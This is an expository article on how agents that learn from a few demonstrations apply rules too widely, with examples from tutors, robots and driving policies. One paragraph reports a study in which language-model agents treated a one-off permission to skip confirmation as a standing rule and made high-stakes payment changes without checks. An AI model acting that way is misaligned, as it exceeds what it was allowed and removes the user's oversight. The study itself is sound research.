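# Over-generalisation from few expert demonstrations and its correction by human feedback

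## What it means to apply a demonstrated rule too widely

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by doing the task in front of it. An expert, or teacher, works through a few examples, and software records each one as a series of situations, each paired with the action the expert took in it. These recordings are called demonstrations, and a learning algorithm uses them to produce an agent that can act on its own. The agent must do more than replay them, because no teacher can show the right action for every situation it will meet. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, call the ability to generalise across situations critical for this reason.

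An agent that can apply a demonstrated rule to new situations can also apply it too widely. It over-generalises when it takes an action the expert demonstrated in a situation where the expert would have done something else. The agent may still perform the action correctly, so checking how well it performs the action will not reveal the mistake.

### A fraction problem

*AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) gives a simple example from school arithmetic. It describes an agent that learns to run a tutoring program for pupils. A teacher typically solves two or three problems by hand in an on-screen form. The agent then attempts new problems, proposing one or more next steps at a time, and the teacher marks each proposal right or wrong. One of the subjects is fraction arithmetic, where the agent has to choose between three procedures. To multiply two fractions, it must multiply the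 numerators together and the denominators together. To add fractions with equal denominators, it must add the numerators. To add fractions with unequal denominators, it must first convert them to a common denominator, which pupils using this tutor signal by ticking a box labelled "I need to convert these fractions before solving".

The agent, still in training, is then given 1/9 + 1/3 and proposes three actions. One is to write 1 in the numerator of the answer, because 1 × 1 = 1. The agent gives each action a certainty score from −100% to 100%, its estimate of how likely the action is to be right. Writing 1 scores 49%, while the correct next action, which by the tutor's procedure should be ticking the conversion box, scores 66%.

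The multiplication is correct, but it solves 1/9 × 1/3, not 1/9 + 1/3. A pupil who followed it through would get 1/27 instead of the right answer, 4/9.

An agent that only ever took its top-rated action would have got this step right, by a margin of 17 points. But a tutoring program also has to judge whatever a pupil types, and one with this rule would wrongly accept the 1. Outside tutoring too, a rule that is too wide can go unnoticed for a long time if the agent rates a better one above it. An earlier paper, *An Interaction Design for Machine Teaching to Develop AI Tutors* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2020), describes a hypothetical agent that has learned to treat cancer and whose first choice of drug has run out. If the teacher only ever looked at the agent's first choices, its second might be a dangerous and unnecessary operation.

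The *situation* is everything the agent can take into account when it acts. Here, that means the two fractions, the sign between them and which boxes are already full. A *feature* is a single property of the situation, such as "the sign is a plus", "the denominators differ" or "the left numerator is 1". An *action* is what the agent does, such as writing 1 in the numerator box. The *policy* is the agent's complete mapping from situations to actions, which may be stored as a list of rules, a stock of remembered cases or the weights of a neural network.

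A *rule* is an action together with its *precondition*, the conditions under which the agent should take that action. In *Why Tutored Problem Solving may be better than Example Study*, Matsuda, Cohen and colleagues (2008) gave the rules of SimStudent, an older agent of the same kind as AI2T, a readable form in which the agent looks at certain elements on the screen, checks whether a condition holds, and if it does, carries out a certain operation. A *positive example* of a rule is a situation in which applying it is right, and a *negative example* is one in which applying it is wrong. The label depends on both the rule and the situation, so the problem 1/9 + 1/3 is a negative example of "multiply the numerators" and a positive example of "convert first".

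### Too wide and too narrow

Let E be the set of situations in which the expert would take some action, and R the set in which the learned rule's precondition holds. The rule over-generalises in situations that are in R but not in E. The opposite error is over-specialisation, where the rule fails to apply in a situation that belongs to E.

A precondition can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose the teacher has demonstrated only 4/5 × 8/3, and the agent has settled on "multiply the numerators when the denominators differ". This rule fits the demonstration, but it also applies to 1/9 + 1/3, where multiplying the numerators is wrong, and excludes 2/7 × 3/7, where it is right. Tightening or loosening the precondition alone would not fix it, because the agent has picked the wrong feature.

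The two errors look very different to the teacher. When every rule is too narrow for the situation, the agent has no action to propose. SimStudent then asks for a hint, which reveals the gap, and the teacher begins to fill it by demonstrating the missing step. When a rule is too wide, the agent proposes an action that looks like a correct one, so someone has to be watching who knows the task well enough to object.

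In *Investigating Differential Error Types between Human and Simulated Learners*, Weitekamp, Ye and colleagues used data from a fraction tutor to separate these errors and compare 117 pupils with simulated learners. They counted requests for help as errors of omission and wrong steps as errors of commission. They found that a simulated learner asked for help either because it had not yet learned the step or because its preconditions for the step were still too specific to the examples it had seen. They took a step attempted out of turn as a sign that the preconditions were too general. Both pupils and agents made almost all their requests for help within their first five chances to practise a skill.

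How often an agent asks for help also depends on the algorithm that learns its preconditions. Over those first five chances, requests for help made up 26% of the errors of agents using TRESTLE, which forms concepts gradually from examples. The share was 8% for agents using decision trees, which sort situations by yes-or-no tests on their features, and 5% for the pupils. Designers can therefore partly choose how often an agent asks for help instead of making a wrong attempt, and they may not always prefer asking. Weitekamp, Ye and colleagues wanted their agents to resemble children, and they discuss ways of making them guess more.

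An overly narrow rule is easy to notice when it leaves the agent with no rule to apply, because the agent stops. But if the agent proposes one correct step and misses another that the teacher would also allow, it has no reason to stop, and the teacher has to notice the missing step. In the 2020 study, some participants forgot to demonstrate steps that the agent had left out. The first case also requires an agent that can stop. Many policies always return some action, so a narrow rule and a wide one can combine into a single mistake. If "convert first" does not yet cover 1/9 + 1/3 but "multiply the numerators" does, the agent can only multiply.

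Nor are watchful teachers reliable judges of when the job is done. Ten students of educational technology trained agents on three-digit addition in the 2020 study, and most of them believed they had finished. None had an agent that allowed every correct step and no incorrect one. (User studies of AI2T itself came out better, though some participants there also stopped too early.)

### What a teacher can tell the agent

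At 1/9 + 1/3 the teacher has several ways to respond, and they put different information into the agent.

*Confirmation* is feedback saying that an action the agent took or proposed was right. The teacher clicks "yes" beside the correct next action, and the problem becomes a positive example for the rule behind it. The click alone does not change the multiplication rule. Whether the agent should infer anything from the teacher's silence about its other proposals is a separate and difficult question.

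*Criticism* is feedback that marks an action as wrong without giving the correct one. When the teacher clicks "no" beside 1 = 1 × 1, the multiplication rule gains a negative example. Something about this situation rules out multiplication, but the click doesn't identify what. It could be the plus sign, the unequal denominators or even the fact that both numerators are 1.

*Relabelling* attaches the correct action to the situation in which the agent erred, in this case ticking the conversion box. The new label is a positive example for conversion. Whether it is also a negative example for multiplication depends on how the agent records examples. In SimStudent, a demonstration of one skill serves as an implicit negative example for all the others, so relabelling would include the criticism as well. This convention is risky where several actions are correct at once. For example, once a pupil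 has decided to convert, the fraction tutor accepts the four conversion steps in any order, so demonstrating one does not make the other three wrong. If the teacher later demonstrates another of these skills in the same place, SimStudent turns the implicit negative example for that skill into a positive one.

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, found that papers use "feedback" both for evaluative feedback, which judges an action, and for corrective feedback, which supplies the right action and so implies that the agent's own was wrong. Confirmation and criticism are evaluative, and relabelling is corrective. A teacher could also state the rule's precondition directly, by saying "you only multiply the numerators when there is a multiplication sign", whereas the other responses convey it only through examples.

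### Why preconditions are harder to teach than actions

A demonstration shows the whole action but reveals very little about its precondition. When a teacher writes 32 in the numerator box for 4/5 × 8/3, AI2T searches for formulas that would produce 32. If it finds several, the teacher can click on the 4 and the 8 to show which numbers were used, which very often leaves a single formula. But the agent has only one situation in which multiplying was right from which to learn the precondition, and that situation has many features that could be relevant.

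The agent lacks examples of where the rule does not apply. An expert who multiplies the numerators of 4/5 × 8/3 does not then work through addition problems to show that their numerators should not be multiplied. Matsuda and colleagues remark that teaching by demonstration mostly yields positive examples only. Chernova and Thomaz say much the same of robotics, and add that researchers do not usually try to model the things a robot should not do because there are so many more of them than things it should do.

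Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *STAND*, give two reasons why it is hard for an expert to state the precondition outright. People have difficulty anticipating how a rule should behave in every edge case, and the features the agent works with may be invisible to the expert or too complicated to display. In the two systems they studied, a few examples were enough for the agent to learn how a task breaks down into subtasks, but learning a precondition often took dozens, both positive and negative.

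In the AI2T simulations, an automated teacher told the agent which formula and numbers produced each demonstrated step, so nearly all the remaining errors had to come from preconditions. The teacher also marked every proposal correctly, which no human can be relied on to do. After 20 problems, agents that learned preconditions with an ordinary decision tree behaved correctly in about 88% of the states of unseen fraction problems, and in about 76% for column addition, where the agent must work out when to carry. Better algorithms reduced these errors considerably.

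SimStudent, an agent that learned to solve algebra equations, would sometimes subtract 2x from both sides of 2x + 3 = 5. This is mathematically valid but brings the solution no closer. The agent kept making such moves in tests even after a tutor had marked them wrong in training, and Matsuda and colleagues concluded that learning when to apply a rule is harder than learning how to perform a step. They studied one agent in one subject, and others have since improved on its learning method, but the later systems ran into the same bottleneck.

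### Where the problem comes from

The wish to teach machines by showing and telling goes back to Alan Turing in 1950 and to the "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959. Programming by demonstration, in which a user shows the computer a procedure on a concrete example instead of writing code, began with Smith's *Pygmalion*, completed in 1975. Scope became a problem when systems began to generalise from recorded actions instead of only replaying them, because they then had to learn when each generalised procedure applied. Robotics researchers faced the same problem, in a literature that was more than thirty years old by 2014. Chernova and Thomaz imagine a household robot that has to load the dishwasher but also learn never to put in the knife with the red handle, because it rusts. In interactive task learning, the setting of AI2T and *STAND*, people instruct an agent during the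 task and often expect it to end up exactly right within a defined area.

When an AI agent applies a rule too widely, it does not ask its overseer the question that would have exposed the error. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on large language models that write notes to themselves between sessions. During a small coding chore, a user would reasonably tell the agent to stop asking for confirmation. This is a permission rather than a demonstration, but the agent must still decide how far it applies, and the agent's notes usually recorded it as a standing rule. Liang and colleagues define the error much as above, as acting on a memory in situations that the original exchange did not warrant. In simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changes to payments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes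 when it had no memory of the chore, and in 66% to 81% when it had its own note, even though nobody had attacked the system.

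## Why a few correct examples do not settle where a rule applies

A single demonstration, such as 4/5 × 8/3, fits many preconditions equally well. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed that a program keep every candidate rule that agrees with the examples so far and delete a candidate when a new example conflicts with it. The remaining candidates make up the version space. Mitchell's example was Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, but the method works for other kinds of rule too.

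The program can define the whole set by two boundaries instead of listing every rule. The *most specific* boundary contains the rules that cover all the positive examples and as little else as possible. The *most general* boundary contains the rules that cover as much as possible without including a negative example. Any rule between the two also fits the data.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the agent describes each fraction problem by ten yes-or-no features, and each precondition is a conjunction, a list of feature values that must all hold. For each feature, the list can require a yes, require a no, or leave the feature out, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible preconditions before the agent has seen any examples. The ten features below are made up for illustration.

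| Feature | 4/5 × 8/3 | 5/7 × 3/7 |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is × | yes | yes |
| The denominators are equal | no | yes |
| The left numerator is even | yes | no |
| The right numerator is even | yes | no |
| The left fraction is less than 1 | yes | yes |
| The right fraction is less than 1 | no | yes |
| The left denominator is odd | yes | yes |
| The right denominator is odd | yes | yes |
| The answer boxes are empty | yes | yes |
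| The conversion box is ticked | no | no |

The expert demonstrates 4/5 × 8/3. A precondition is consistent with this example if, for each of the ten features, it either requires the value this problem has or omits the feature, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 preconditions remain. The most specific one requires all ten values. The most general one requires none, which makes the rule "always multiply the numerators".

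Then the expert demonstrates 5/7 × 3/7, which differs from the earlier problem in four features. None of those four can be a condition, because the expert multiplied whichever value they had. That leaves six possible conditions, which can be combined into 2⁶ = 64 rules. A third demonstration, 9/4 × 1/6, would rule out three more conditions and leave 8 rules, because its left fraction is greater than 1 and both its denominators are even.

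After that the going gets harder. If experts never tick the conversion box before multiplying, the box will be unticked in every positive example the agent ever receives. No demonstration can then remove "the box is unticked" as a possible condition, and a rule that relied on it alone would multiply at 1/9 + 1/3, where the box starts out unticked too. (Neural learners pick up spurious features of this kind as well.)

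The rule "always multiply" also survives, however many correct examples the expert gives. A positive example eliminates a rule only if the rule fails to apply there, and a rule with no conditions always applies. Positive examples move the most specific boundary outwards but leave the most general one unchanged. Only a negative example, such as a "no" at 1/9 + 1/3, can eliminate "always multiply".

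### The agent still has to choose

After two demonstrations, 64 rules remain. The agent is then given 1/9 + 1/3, which meets five of the six possible conditions and lacks only the × sign. The 32 rules that do not require the sign would wrongly lead the agent to multiply, and the other 32 would not. Multiplying is right for 1/2 × 3/4, but both denominators are even, so only the 16 rules that do not depend on either denominator apply. Taking a majority vote among the rules does not help, because it would reject the correct multiplication and tie on the incorrect one.

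When several rules fit the examples, which one an agent adopts depends on what machine-learning researchers call the learner's bias. Given the same demonstrations, an agent that adopts the most specific rule will over-specialise and multiply in neither problem, while one that adopts the most general rule will over-generalise and multiply in both.

An agent that chooses the most specific rule will never act where the expert would not, provided that the expert's own precondition is a conjunction of features the agent can see. That precondition is then in the version space, and the most specific rule applies only where every rule in the version space applies. With few examples, however, the agent will often fail to act when it should. After two demonstrations, the most specific rule covers 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations of features. If the expert's rule is "the sign is ×", which covers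 512, the agent would act in only about 3% of the situations in which it should.

The guarantee against over-generalising fails if the expert's precondition contains an "or". Suppose a householder runs the dishwasher when it is full or when guests are coming. One demonstration has a full machine and no guests, and another has a half-empty machine and guests. The most specific conjunction that covers both cannot include a condition on either the load or the guests, so even the most cautious agent that learns conjunctions will run a half-empty dishwasher when no guests are coming.

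Restricting rules to conjunctions is therefore a substantial assumption, but some restriction is unavoidable. If a precondition could be any set of situations, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible preconditions, and one positive example would rule out exactly half. In each of the 1,023 situations the agent had not seen, half of the remaining rules would apply and half would not, so the agent would have learned nothing about those situations. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* makes the general point that the restriction to conjunctions makes prediction possible. It contrasts this with decision trees, which can represent any yes-or-no function and depend instead on a preference for small trees.

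If every example is positive, the smallest decision tree that fits the data has no tests and classifies every case as positive. A learner that selects small trees therefore needs negative examples, even if they are only implicit, as in SimStudent.

### What more positive examples can achieve

Even if the expert keeps giving correct examples, they may not settle where the rule applies. E. Mark Gold studied a version of this problem in 1967, prompted partly by the way children learn to speak. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that followed. In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings. The learner receives strings from the language one at a time, and every string in it eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle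 on the right one. The strings in the language correspond to the situations in which the rule applies.

Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. In the proof, the learner sees one string from the infinite language repeatedly until it guesses the language containing only that string. It must eventually guess this, because that is one of the finite languages it has to be able to learn. A second string is then added, and the pair is repeated until the learner guesses the language containing exactly those two, then a third is added, and so on. Continued forever, this process presents every string of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

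A learner could avoid this problem by guessing the infinite language early and keeping that guess. But if the true language were one of the finite ones, the learner would have over-generalised, and no positive example would ever contradict its guess. Negative examples solve this because the learner can go through a numbered list of candidate languages and drop each one that a labelled string contradicts, and every wrong candidate will eventually be contradicted.

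Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, credits Dana Angluin with fully characterising, in work published in 1980, which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Her condition is roughly that each language has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that are not all contained in any narrower language in the collection. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the tell-tales. Once the learner has seen a language's tell-tale, it can adopt that language without the risk that a narrower one was correct.

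Any finite collection of rules passes this test, including conjunctions over ten features. For example, two multiplication problems that differ in everything except the sign are a tell-tale for "the sign is ×", and an agent that always adopts the most specific rule that fits its examples will be exactly right once it has seen them. Lange and colleagues give another of Angluin's results, that it is enough for each string to belong to only finitely many languages in the collection. Gold's theorem therefore does not prove that agents cannot learn the scope of fraction rules from correct examples.

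The positive result is little assurance to someone who gives only three demonstrations, though. It assumes that every situation in which the rule applies will eventually appear, and an expert who never ticks the conversion box before multiplying breaks that assumption. It also puts no limit on how long the learner may take to reach its final guess, and as Lange and colleagues note, in general no procedure can determine whether the learner has already reached it.

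### Narrowing a rule by probability

Even when two rules both fit the examples, the examples can make one more likely than the other. If the expert could multiply numerators anywhere, it would be a strange coincidence for every demonstration to contain a × sign. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum formalised this intuition as the size principle, in work on how people learn a concept from a few positive examples.

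Suppose the examples are drawn independently and at random from the situations where the true rule applies. Under a rule that covers |h| situations, each example has probability 1/|h|, and n examples together have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ. If the rule fails to cover any one of the examples, that joint probability is zero. Among the rules that cover every example, those that cover fewer situations make the examples more probable, by a factor that grows exponentially with n.

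Three examples can fit both a rule that covers 10 situations and one that covers 100. The narrow rule gives them a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand, while the broad rule gives them one in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. A learner that initially considered the broad rule 100 times more plausible would now prefer the narrow one by 10 to 1.

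On this view, demonstrations can count against "always multiply". That rule covers all 1,024 combinations of features, while "the sign is ×" covers 512, so each demonstration doubles the odds against the broader rule. After ten demonstrations the ratio is 1,024 to 1. The probability of "always multiply" never reaches zero, but a learner can reasonably stop acting on the rule.

The same arithmetic can also lead the agent to a rule that is too narrow. After the two demonstrations in the table, the rule with all six remaining conditions covers 16 combinations, and the examples are 32² = 1,024 times as probable under it as under "the sign is ×". An agent that followed the likelihood alone would choose the six-condition rule and refuse nearly every multiplication problem. To avoid this, it needs more varied examples or a strong prior preference for short rules, and that preference is again a bias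 that does not come from the examples.

This argument depends on the sampling assumption. Suppose instead that the problems come from a worksheet headed "Multiplying fractions", and the expert solves whatever is on it. The sign is then always × because the worksheet contains only multiplication problems. An expert who believed in multiplying the numerators whatever the sign would have written the same answers. Both rules therefore predict the demonstrations equally well, and the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many problems the expert solves.

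Researchers call it *strong sampling* when examples are drawn at random from the situations where the rule applies, and *weak sampling* when something unrelated to the rule picks the situations, as in the worksheet case. Much teaching by demonstration looks more like weak sampling, because the expert works on whatever happens to need doing. An agent that treats the resulting run of similar cases as evidence about the rule will be overconfident.

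### When any correct answer will do

Part of the trouble comes from requiring the exact precondition. *Language Generation in the Limit* keeps Gold's set-up but weakens the goal. The agent must reach a point after which it can keep producing new strings in the language, but it need not identify the language. This is possible for every list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, including lists on which identification is impossible.

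In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to demonstrations, with the fine-tuning of language models on expert answers in mind. A question may have many correct answers, and the expert demonstrates one for each training question. The agent must then answer new questions from the same source, and any correct answer will do. Analyses of this problem commonly assume that the expert's way of choosing between correct answers belongs to some small known family. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the *standard of correctness* is one of a known, finite set of candidates, and they allow the expert to choose between correct answers in any way.

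Training on demonstrations usually uses maximum likelihood, which selects the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. Under this weaker assumption, it can fail even with only two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate standards, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. If only 0 is correct, every demonstration is a 0, and the permissive standard fits them all, just as "always multiply" did. The agent copies the expert on questions it has seen, but maximum likelihood does not rule out answering 1 on new ones. If almost all the questions it meets are new, it can be wrong almost every time.

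One fix is to assume that the expert picks evenly among the correct answers, which applies the size principle to answers. This works in the example with 0 and 1, because the narrower standard then has the higher likelihood. But Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner relying on this assumption can still fail badly when the expert does not pick evenly.

Correct demonstrations can lead an agent to the wrong standard, even on a single question with twenty possible answers. Standard A accepts answers 1 to 10. Standard B, the true standard, accepts answer 1 and answers 11 to 20, eleven in all. The expert always gives answer 1. If each standard's accepted answers are treated as equally likely, each demonstration has a probability of 1/10 under A and 1/11 under B. The evidence therefore appears to favour A, and every further demonstration makes the agent more confident in it. After a hundred demonstrations,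 the ratio is more than 13,000 to 1. The agent then picks evenly from A's ten answers and is right one time in ten.

Yet the agent could have been right all along without knowing which standard was true, by giving answer 1, which both accept. Joshi and colleagues build their learners on this observation. The simplest one gives the answer that the most remaining standards accept. If all of them accept some answer, the learner cannot be wrong, and if no such answer exists, the expert's next answer rules out at least one standard. The learner therefore makes fewer mistakes than there are candidate standards. This guarantee is weak, since for some sets of 1,024 candidates the learner can make 511 mistakes.

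Their better learner gives each standard a weight of 1 to begin with, and chooses the answer with the greatest total weight behind it. After the expert's answer arrives, it updates the weights as follows:

- A standard that rejects the expert's answer drops to zero.
- A standard that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the agent's own doubles.
- A standard that accepts both stays as it was.

The agent does all this without ever finding out whether its own answer was right. Because that answer had the most weight behind it, doubling can't add more weight than the eliminations remove, so the total never rises. But the true standard's weight doubles each time the agent makes a mistake. After M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total, so with 1,024 candidates the agent can make at most ten mistakes. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a precursor, a method published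 by Syed and Schapire in 2007 that can be adapted to give a similar guarantee, though in general a slower one.

This guarantee is useful for an agent that only has to act. A tutoring program also has to judge pupils' answers, so it needs to know every correct answer, which the guarantee does not ensure. For example, an agent can keep answering 0 without ever learning whether 1 is also acceptable.

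### Choosing the examples

Some examples eliminate many more rules than others, so a teacher who chooses examples well should need fewer of them. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) reports results from a simulated robot that builds block towers. The robot had to learn which material belongs at which level, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that, together with background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one. The training examples showed towers of two and three blocks. The tests also required a tower of four and used sites that had been blocked during training.

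When a program drew the examples at random, the system needed about 243 on average to get all three rules exactly right (40 for the materials, 166 for the definition of a tower and 37 for the sites). When Borys and Stepanova picked them by hand, trying to cover more constraints with each one, 77 were enough. The definition of a tower, which had to work for any height, took the most examples either way.

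The threefold reduction in examples is large, but it is weaker evidence about demonstrations than it appears, because the examples include negative ones, such as a stone block on top of a glass one or a tower on a forbidden site. The program kept all the positive examples and drew only the negative ones at random. Borys and Stepanova also count each example separately, though one recording of a tower being built can supply several. Their comparison shows that selection matters when both kinds of example are available, but not how much well-chosen positive examples could achieve alone. Without any negative examples, a rule that accepted every pile of blocks on every site would have met the system's criterion.

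They also chose the examples knowing the rules they wanted the system to find. A teacher who cannot put a precondition into words may find it harder to pick examples that convey it.

In some runs the robot built the required towers with rules that were not exactly right, so success at the task was a poor check on the rules. Much of the learning also depended on knowledge that Borys and Stepanova wrote in by hand. They specified which properties each rule could use, and the training examples never showed where wooden blocks go, because the system already contained a line placing wood at the fourth level.

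Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) rely on such knowledge more heavily in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*. Their robot system, BISON, starts with a domain theory that lists what must be true before each action and what changes after it. Given a demonstration and its goal, BISON works backwards from the goal, keeps the facts that the actions depended on, and replaces the particular objects with variables. If someone carries a red cup to a table, the result is a rule such as "if you are holding an object and standing where it is meant to go, put it down". No action in the theory depends on colour, so BISON leaves out the cup's colour without needing a second demonstration with a blue one.

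Rules of this kind solved planning problems with 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute, not counting the physical movements. But their scope can be only as accurate as the domain theory behind them. A theory that omits rust would produce a dishwasher-loading rule that covers everything, including Chernova and Thomaz's red-handled knife.

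## How irrelevant features make different situations look the same

BISON left the cup's colour out of its rule because someone had already written down what each action depends on. A neural network usually has no such list, and it takes in a whole camera image or a long row of sensor readings. In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest way of learning from demonstrations, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the expert's recorded actions well. The network can come to rely on any feature that helps the prediction, whether or not the expert paid attention to it. If an irrelevant feature accompanies an action throughout the demonstrations, the network may treat two situations as alike because they share that feature, even though the expert would act differently in them.

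### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

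A policy that makes this mistake can still match the recorded driving almost perfectly. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 50 of them, with the light turning on and off one frame after the pedal is pressed and released. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets 998 frames right and two wrong, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. On the road, the same policy never brakes, because the light is off when the car sets out and only braking would turn it on. Its rule "keep going while the light is off" is far too broad, since it also applies when a pedestrian steps into the road.

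Recordings held back from training would not expose the problem, because an expert was driving in those too and the light still tracked the pedal. The correlation breaks down only when the policy takes over and its own actions start to determine what it sees. Researchers call this change in the situations a policy meets *distributional shift*. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy can withstand it only by relying on the true causes of the expert's actions. In causal notation, it must learn p(A | do(X)), the probability of action A if somebody *set* the features X by hand. In the recorded frames, the driver is very likely to be braking when the brake light is lit, but wiring the light to stay on would not make the driver brake.

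### Why more input can make a policy worse

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information helps or harms a learner, using two standard control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained networks with identical architectures on the same demonstrations in two versions of each task. Only one version included the expert's previous action, either as an additional number in the network's input or as a symbol drawn on the screen.

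Experts tend to continue what they are doing, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. All of them had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it, but played worse.

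De Haan and colleagues added the spurious feature by hand in these tests, but they also reproduce figures from an earlier driving experiment, set in a near-photorealistic video game, in which nobody had added one. The experiment compared a policy that saw the car's recent path with one that did not. The policy with the history had the lower prediction error on held-out driving (a perplexity of 0.834, against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance (145, against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5, against 3.4). The collision figures have wide margins of error, but the other driving measures also favour the policy without the history.

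The policy that drove worse had the lower error on held-out demonstrations, so a designer who chose between policies by this usual measure of progress would have picked it.

### Working out which features the expert used

If a situation has n features, the expert might have been using any of 2ⁿ sets of them. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to represent a policy for each set. At each training step, they switch off a random selection of features and give the network a list of which ones are off. Several of the resulting policies may fit the demonstrations about equally well, like the rules left in a version space, so choosing between them requires new evidence.

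The algorithm can get evidence from the expert by running a mixture of the policies, finding the situations where they disagree most, and asking what to do there. In the car example, a policy that relies on pedestrians and one that relies on the brake light agree in most frames. They disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, so the algorithm asks about that situation. The expert brakes, which is evidence against the policy that relies on the light.

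The other source is trials in the environment, each of which runs one of the policies for a whole episode and records its total reward. This avoids putting a human driver in dangerous situations to see what they would do, but the environment has to supply the reward, and someone has to be willing to let bad policies run. There are too many policies to try them all, so the algorithm fits one weight per feature to estimate how much using that feature helps.

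Both methods identified the right features on MountainCar and Hopper. Trials took tens of episodes. Expert queries did better than DAgger, a widely used method in which the expert labels the situations that the learner's own policy gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, only the trials worked. De Haan and colleagues think the queries failed there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy scores.

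The search also needs each feature to describe one thing. A single pixel doesn't represent an object such as a brake light, so for the Atari games a second network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with this property. To test how much this mattered, de Haan and colleagues mixed the three numbers in MountainCar so that each combined real causes with the previous action. Rewards fell from −140 to −165 with expert queries, and from −137 to −145 with trials.

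Larger inputs make it much harder to search for the relevant features. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot policy that learns during training which observations matter. Its image encoder turns each picture into 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, which gives 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to search. The same system succeeded only 2% of the time when it had to use every observation, although insufficient training in that condition may partly explain this.

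Other researchers have shortened the search by using knowledge from outside the demonstrations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, which allows a simpler method that needs no trials in the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's initial state and use the results to mask spurious features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a feature the expert used. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a human was looking to steer the network towards the parts of the image that matter.

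None of this is a general cure. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions of the problem, including driving policies that see their own speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. So far, each version has required either its own fix or querying an expert during training, as DAgger does, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another. There is also some disagreement about the cause, since at least one earlier paper attributed the problem to feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs instead of causal confusion. The two explanations overlap a good deal, because in the brake-light example the feedback turns a harmless correlation into a failure.

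### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

Policies trained on much larger datasets can still learn these correlations. Open X-Embodiment, which has been used to train many general-purpose robot policies, contains more than a million recorded episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three policies trained on it the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three consistently went to pick up the Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

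Xing and colleagues trace this to how people assemble such datasets. Each dataset combines many batches, each from one laboratory with its own cameras, backgrounds and short list of tasks. The camera angle is irrelevant to the right action, but it identifies the batch, and the batch narrows down the task. A network can therefore predict much of what the robot will do without using the instruction.

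They calculate the strength of this link in a simplified case with two batches that share no tasks or viewpoints. Within each batch, tasks and viewpoints vary independently. The measure is normalised mutual information, which runs from 0, when the viewpoint carries no information about the task, to 1, when each determines the other. In this case it equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two batches, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per batch, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints per batch, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third.

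Even then, every viewpoint still identifies its batch, so the shortcut remains, though it is a smaller part of what there is to learn. Removing it requires the batches to overlap. If both contain the same tasks or the same viewpoints in the same proportions, the viewpoint carries no information about the task.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π₀, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on two sets of demonstrations, one showing the first object only from camera A and the other showing the second object only from camera B. When they asked for the second object using camera A, the arm performed the task for the first object. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. Separately, they used an image generator to produce the missing camera views of the original demonstrations.

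| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The shortcut score is a human judgement of the extent to which the arm performed the wrong task because of the camera. The experiment was small, and Xing and colleagues do not claim to have identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection.

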